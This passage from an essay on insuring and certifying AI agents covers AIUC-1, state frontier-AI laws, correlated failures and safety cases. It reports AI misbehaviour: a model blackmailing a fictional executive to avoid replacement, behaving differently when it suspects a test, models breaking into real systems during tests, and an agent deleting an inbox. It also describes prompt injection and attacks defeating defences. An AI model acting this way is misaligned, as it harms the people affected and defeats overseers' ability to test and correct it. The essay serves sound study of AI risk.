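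An insurer that excludes AI doesn't need safety evidence, so it treats a company with a well-tested agent no better than a careless one. It is not yet clear how common these exclusions will be. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, but Verisk did not know how many had adopted them. A founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI cover, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt them immediately. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin also expects rapid adoption, but she says broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI. Until an insurer adds an exclusion, its policy may cover AI losses simply because it doesn't mention them.

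### What specialist insurers look at

The insurance adviser Joerg Proeve describes the small market for dedicated cover in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

| Seller | Main basis for the cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Agreed accuracy thresholds; the policy pays if the model falls below them |
| Armilla | Its evaluations of more than 500 AI systems |
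| AIUC | Its own certification of the system |
| Testudo | Data on lawsuits about AI |
| Ordinary technology insurers | Revenue, headcount, industry and past claims |

The insurers in the last row make up the largest part of the market. They may add a clause about AI to a technology policy, but they price it as they would cover for payroll software. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI cover "immaterial".

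Testudo insures companies that use other firms' AI, and pays for losses such as defamation, leaked data and injuries caused by relying on an AI's output. It promises customers no invasive audits. It will not yet insure AI developers, or vendors that customise a model to build their own product.

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that insurers should base the price of coverage on how much authority the customer has given the system. Zhu's scale starts with assistants that only produce text, then moves to tools that prepare actions for a human to approve, agents that complete transactions on their own, groups of agents, and finally systems that control physical equipment. As with the levels of driving automation, a higher level gives a human less chance to catch a mistake. The same model might pose a much larger risk when it can move money than when it only drafts letters.

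### Certifying a refund agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements, some of them optional. A vendor that wants a certificate chooses an auditor accredited by AIUC. If the auditor is BSI, it checks the vendor's policies and controls, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Another auditor, LRQA, says the testing involves thousands of simulated attacks every quarter.

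AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, uses the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company using it would assemble evidence in roughly this order:

1. It states what the agent may do, such as refund existing customers up to $200.
2. It shows the settings that limit the agent to approved payment tools and cap the size or number of refunds.
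3. It keeps a record of each action the agent takes through those tools.
4. An outside tester tries to make the agent issue forbidden refunds or open restricted data. AIUC-1 calls for such tests at least every three months.
5. A report sets out the pass criteria, the failures, the repairs and the remaining risk, and the company decides whether to accept that risk.

This amounts to a small safety case for one use of one agent. AIUC argues that tests of the underlying model cannot replace such a case, because a well-behaved model can still do damage if someone connects it to the wrong bank account. Like California's permit rules, the 51 requirements set no maximum failure rate.

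The security specialist Lenny Zeltser raises three problems in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers, so it may not apply to the version on sale. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The most serious is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the companies they rated.

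AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. The strength of that real incentive depends on how AIUC shares losses with Beazley, the insurer behind its policies. AIUC itself warns that reliance on a few testing firms could create "correlated false confidence", because many companies would share blind spots.

The voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its agents through AIUC-1 certification, according to LRQA. In that case, test evidence affected whether an insurer offered cover. The premium is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether better test results would have lowered it.

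### What state laws ask of developers

Three American states have passed laws about frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| State | Main evidence required of large developers | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Published safety framework; serious incidents reported within 15 days | January 2026 |
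| New York (RAISE Act) | Published safety framework; serious incidents reported within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

These laws govern the company that develops the model. The developer's framework explains how it looks for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. A retailer that buys access to a model and lets it issue refunds does not have to file anything under these laws, and the developer's framework is unlikely to mention refunds.

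The frameworks resemble the safety self-assessments that car companies publish voluntarily, but the law requires the frameworks, and a developer can be fined for not complying, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York. No official has to approve the framework before the developer releases a model. Illinois's audits will add an outside check, though an auditor might confirm only that a developer follows its own framework.

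The incident reports will also be less useful for statistics than federal crash reports. Companies must report many minor robotaxi collisions to NHTSA, whereas California's AI law concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. An agent that pays the wrong supplier a thousand times would probably not appear in these reports. To price coverage for agents, an insurer needs data on such ordinary losses and on the number of payments that went well.

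### Proposals for testing before release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supported the state laws, but in June 2026 its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was "no longer sufficient". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

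Several federal bills followed, though none appears to have become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict a risky model. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill followed a hack by an OpenAI model.

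A Senate draft goes further. It would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also override state AI laws. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Congress faces a similar choice about whether to override state laws on driverless cars.

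A testing requirement does not necessarily delay a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI, the federal centre for AI testing, would evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. If the centre could finish four evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted eight models, half would reach the public without a completed evaluation, even though every developer had obeyed the law.

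Amodei's later proposal would put evaluators inside the companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its principles, which include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. In September, Anthropic said it was giving outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Such access would address a weakness that the Cruise crash exposed, because evaluators who can look at the records don't depend on what the company chooses to show at a meeting. It works only if evaluators can report bad news without losing access.

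### Tasks are harder to compare than miles

The obvious measure of an agent's exposure is the number of tasks it completes. Tasks differ from one another much more than miles do, but software can count them automatically, which is easier than estimating how far human drivers travel.

Suppose agent A issues 10,000 refunds of $50 each, and agent B makes 100 supplier payments of $50,000 each. Both send one payment in a thousand to the wrong account. Agent A will misdirect about ten payments, worth $500 in total. Agent B will misdirect 0.1 payments on average, for an expected loss of $5,000. B's expected loss is ten times A's, even though they have the same failure rate per task.

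AIUC suggests recording other measures, such as the maximum value of the transactions an agent can make, how quickly it can make them, how many sensitive records it can open, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. An insurer could use these to estimate the worst loss, but they would not add up to a single number for comparing a bank's agent with a hospital's.

The human benchmark is even harder to establish. Police reports and insurance claims record how often people crash, but few businesses keep a reliable count of their employees' mistakes. A company could measure its own benchmark by checking a sample of its employees' work. If clerks make one error in every 1,000 payments, the company would have to check about 96,000 payments to estimate that rate to within 20 per cent.

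Average human performance is of little use as a baseline for some risks. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a developer has to ask how far that person would get without it. That depends on the person's skill and the other tools available, and nobody can test it by letting people try to build one.

### Agents can have firm limits and unlimited inputs

AIUC's "operating envelope" is close to a car's operational design domain. It lists the tasks, users, data, tools and actions a company has approved for an agent, along with spending limits and when the agent needs human approval. A regulator could approve an agent for refunds under $200 the way California approves a robotaxi for certain roads.

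Some limits on an AI agent can be firmer than those on a robotaxi. A payment system can reject every refund above $200, whatever the agent tries, but a robotaxi cannot prevent heavy rain from starting halfway through a trip.

The agent's inputs are much harder to limit. A customer can write anything in an email, including hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent (prompt injection). The broker Gallagher Re says fixed safeguards cannot cover the effectively infinite range of possible inputs, according to a summary of its report in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Evidence that a hard limit works can therefore be stronger than evidence that the agent will behave well within that limit. A $200 cap on each refund would stop a $5,000 refund but not 500 improper refunds of $150, which would cost $75,000.

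### A change may come from someone else's update

A robotaxi company generally controls its own driving software. A business that uses an AI agent may depend on one firm for the model, another for the program that runs it and several more for the tools the agent uses. Any of these firms may release an update, and the business might not realise that its earlier tests no longer apply to the system it is running.

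AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after a material change, such as a new model version, different instructions, an additional tool, wider permissions, more memory or a new group of customers. The business would retest only the parts that the change could affect, as long as it could show that the rest had stayed the same. This advice is stricter than California's rules for robotaxis, which require no new test miles after a software update.

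The quarterly tests in AIUC-1 can miss short-lived versions of a model. If a provider updates its model every month, two of the three versions in a quarter may never be tested. If the provider allows it, the business could keep the old version until it has tested the new one, though security fixes are harder to postpone.

Repeating a test is far cheaper for an agent than for a car. Gallagher Re notes that running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. Testers can also give an agent a copy of the email or payment software it will use, which reproduces its working conditions more closely than a driving simulator reproduces a street. The copy still has to contain realistic customers and attackers.

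### Why 10,000 clean payments may be only one trial

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 payments without a loss. The rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. But this assumes that each payment has the same chance of failing, regardless of how the others turned out.

If the 10,000 payments come from 100 invoice templates, each used 100 times, the agent will tend to handle every copy of a template the same way. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 payments provide about as much evidence as 198 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.5 per cent, fifty times the original figure.

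The same problem is worse for an insurer that covers many customers. Suppose 100 businesses use the same model and together make a million payments a month. Compare two ways in which payments could fail:

| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| How failures happen | Each payment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing | Each month there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw makes 1 per cent of all payments fail |
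| Average failures per month | 100 | 100 |
| Typical month | About 80 to 120 | None |
| Bad month | Almost never above 150 | 10,000 |

If each failure costs $1,000, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 a month in both cases. With independent errors, it can charge a little more than that and rarely be surprised. With the shared flaw, it will probably pay nothing for years and then owe $10 million in a single month, more than eight years of average claims.

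A test of 10,000 payments during a normal month would find no failures in the second case. That month counts as one trial of the shared flaw, however many payments it contains. Even after twelve months without a failure, the chance of the flaw causing failures in a given month could be as high as 22 per cent.

Driverless cars can also fail together. Hundreds of Waymo's cars stopped during San Francisco's power cut because they needed remote help at once. But that failure affected one company's cars in one city, whereas a popular AI model may be used in banks, hospitals and shops around the world. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues warned in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) that the failure of a single model could affect many applications. According to Reinsurance News, Gallagher Re also fears simultaneous claims across several sectors.

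*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider that cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. Insurers can limit such losses by capping their total payout for AI claims or by tracking how many customers depend on each model. Neither step makes the agents safer, but tracking does require customers to disclose which model they use.

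### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently, which a car's brakes can't do. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The runs were grouped by what the model wrote, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The model is also old by now. But a gap that large makes a good test result hard to interpret.

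Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Engineers had written the deception deliberately, and investigators could find the code. An AI model can also learn to recognise tests, but this can happen without anyone intending it, and there may be no single piece of code to find.

Attackers create a second difficulty. A thief may try thousands of messages on a payment agent until one works, whereas pedestrians do not usually study a robotaxi's software for flaws to exploit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences against attacks on language models. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A failure rate measured against past attacks may therefore be a poor guide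 to how often future attacks will succeed.

Investigators can also find it hard to establish what an agent did. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary James Li, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. The records of the incident were sparse. An agent given the same instructions twice may also act differently each time, so one successful test proves little, and even thirty successful repetitions would still allow a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

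AIUC recommends keeping records of each input, action, permission and human approval, somewhat like those from a car's data recorder. It warns against relying on a model's written reasoning, because the model may not have followed the steps it describes.

### When the test itself did the damage

In 2026, several companies' models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases the company disclosed between July and September. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

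Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. CNN (2026) reported a similar break-in by a Meta model, and The Indian Express (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

Testers usually worry that a model will behave well because it thinks it is being tested. Here the models may have been less careful because they believed they were in a test. A developer cannot solve both problems simply by making its tests more realistic or by telling the model that nothing is real.

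Uber's crash in Tempe had already shown that testing can kill someone. But a test car endangers only the people near it, and a safety driver can brake. An agent with an internet connection can reach a company on another continent in seconds, perhaps before anyone reviews its first action. The closest equivalent of a test track is an isolated computer network, and in these cases the isolation had failed. A regulator that requires dangerous tests before release should also ask how the developer will contain them.

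The incidents also show a gap in the reporting laws. They may not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody is known to have been hurt. Aviation and road safety officials would want to hear about such near misses.

### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers have adapted the safety case to frontier models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

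Inability is the easiest to support with tests. Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer might do this for cyberattacks. The developer works out how an attacker might use the model and which steps the attacker would need help with. It then gives the model tasks that represent those steps and tries hard to get the best possible performance. If the model still fails, the developer argues that it would not help a real attacker much.

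That argument stops working when the model passes. Risk & Insurance reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos model strong at offensive cyber tasks. The developer of such a model has to rely on safeguards, restricted access or evidence about how the model tends to behave, all of which are harder to test.

In 2025 Anthropic published something close to a full safety case, which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or other users' systems. It judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion, but disputed some of the reasoning. Both documents were public, whereas California gives the public less evidence about robotaxis. But the argument concerned severe harm from the model in general, so a bank could not use it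 to show that its payment agent was reliable.

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers probably won't be able to make a convincing safety case for very powerful systems in time, and that they are unlikely to stop when they can't. The second claim depends partly on law, since a regulator with the power to block a model could make a company wait. The first problem is harder to address. An engineer can trace how a damaged cable would disable a car's brakes, but nobody can yet work out from a language model's design everything it might do. The safety case therefore has to rest largely on tests, and the model may recognise when it is being tested.

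### Could insurers set the standards?

AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist expects insurers to lead. In an interview with Fortune (2025), he pointed to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, the laboratories that test electrical appliances and the crash tests that car insurers developed. Weil and colleagues argue that if insurers charge less to companies that meet a safety standard, developers have a financial reason to meet it, and that a law requiring insurance would extend that pressure to companies that would rather go without.

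In the historical examples, insurers could learn which buildings and cars cost more because they saw many similar fires and crashes. Few claims have involved agents so far, and Proeve has not seen anyone show publicly that a better test score predicts fewer or smaller claims. Gallagher Re also considers current benchmarks unfit for underwriting. Developers sometimes train models on material from the tests, and the top scores on some benchmarks are clustered near 100 per cent, so an insurer cannot use the scores to tell a good risk from a bad one.

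Zhu is more optimistic, because insurers began covering cyberattacks before they had a long claims history. They estimated losses from imagined scenarios and shared the risk with reinsurers. Proeve draws the opposite lesson from the same market, where insurers spent years accepting customers' answers to questionnaires about security measures. Many customers had not installed those measures properly, but insurers didn't check until a wave of ransomware in 2020 and 2021 forced them to. Insurers could also scan a company's network from outside, whereas an outsider cannot see what an AI agent has permission to do.

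Customers and insurers both sometimes have reasons to avoid inspections by the insurer. Customers fear the insurer will use their data to dispute a claim. Proeve, who used to work for a cyber insurance agency, says an insurer may also be sued if it discovers a weakness and does nothing about it. An independent testing body could help with both problems, but someone would have to pay for it without gaining control over the results. Gallagher Re adds that testers need access to the models. If developers release their most capable models only to selected partners, insurers may charge more simply because they don't know the risk.

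The record of driverless cars gives Kvist's argument only modest support. No one has shown that Waymo's low claim rate changed a premium, and large companies can meet California's financial requirement without an underwriter. The biggest AI developers could also insure themselves. Insurers probably have more influence over smaller vendors, whose customers may refuse to buy an uninsured agent.

Insurance is least suited to the largest risks. Weil and colleagues note that a catastrophe could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a developer and its insurers could pay at most $5 billion, a $100 billion disaster would cost them no more than a $5 billion one, so they would have little financial reason to prevent the additional harm. Weil and colleagues propose larger punitive damages in smaller cases, including near misses, to make developers pay for the catastrophic risks they took.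 Courts would then have to estimate how close each incident came to catastrophe.
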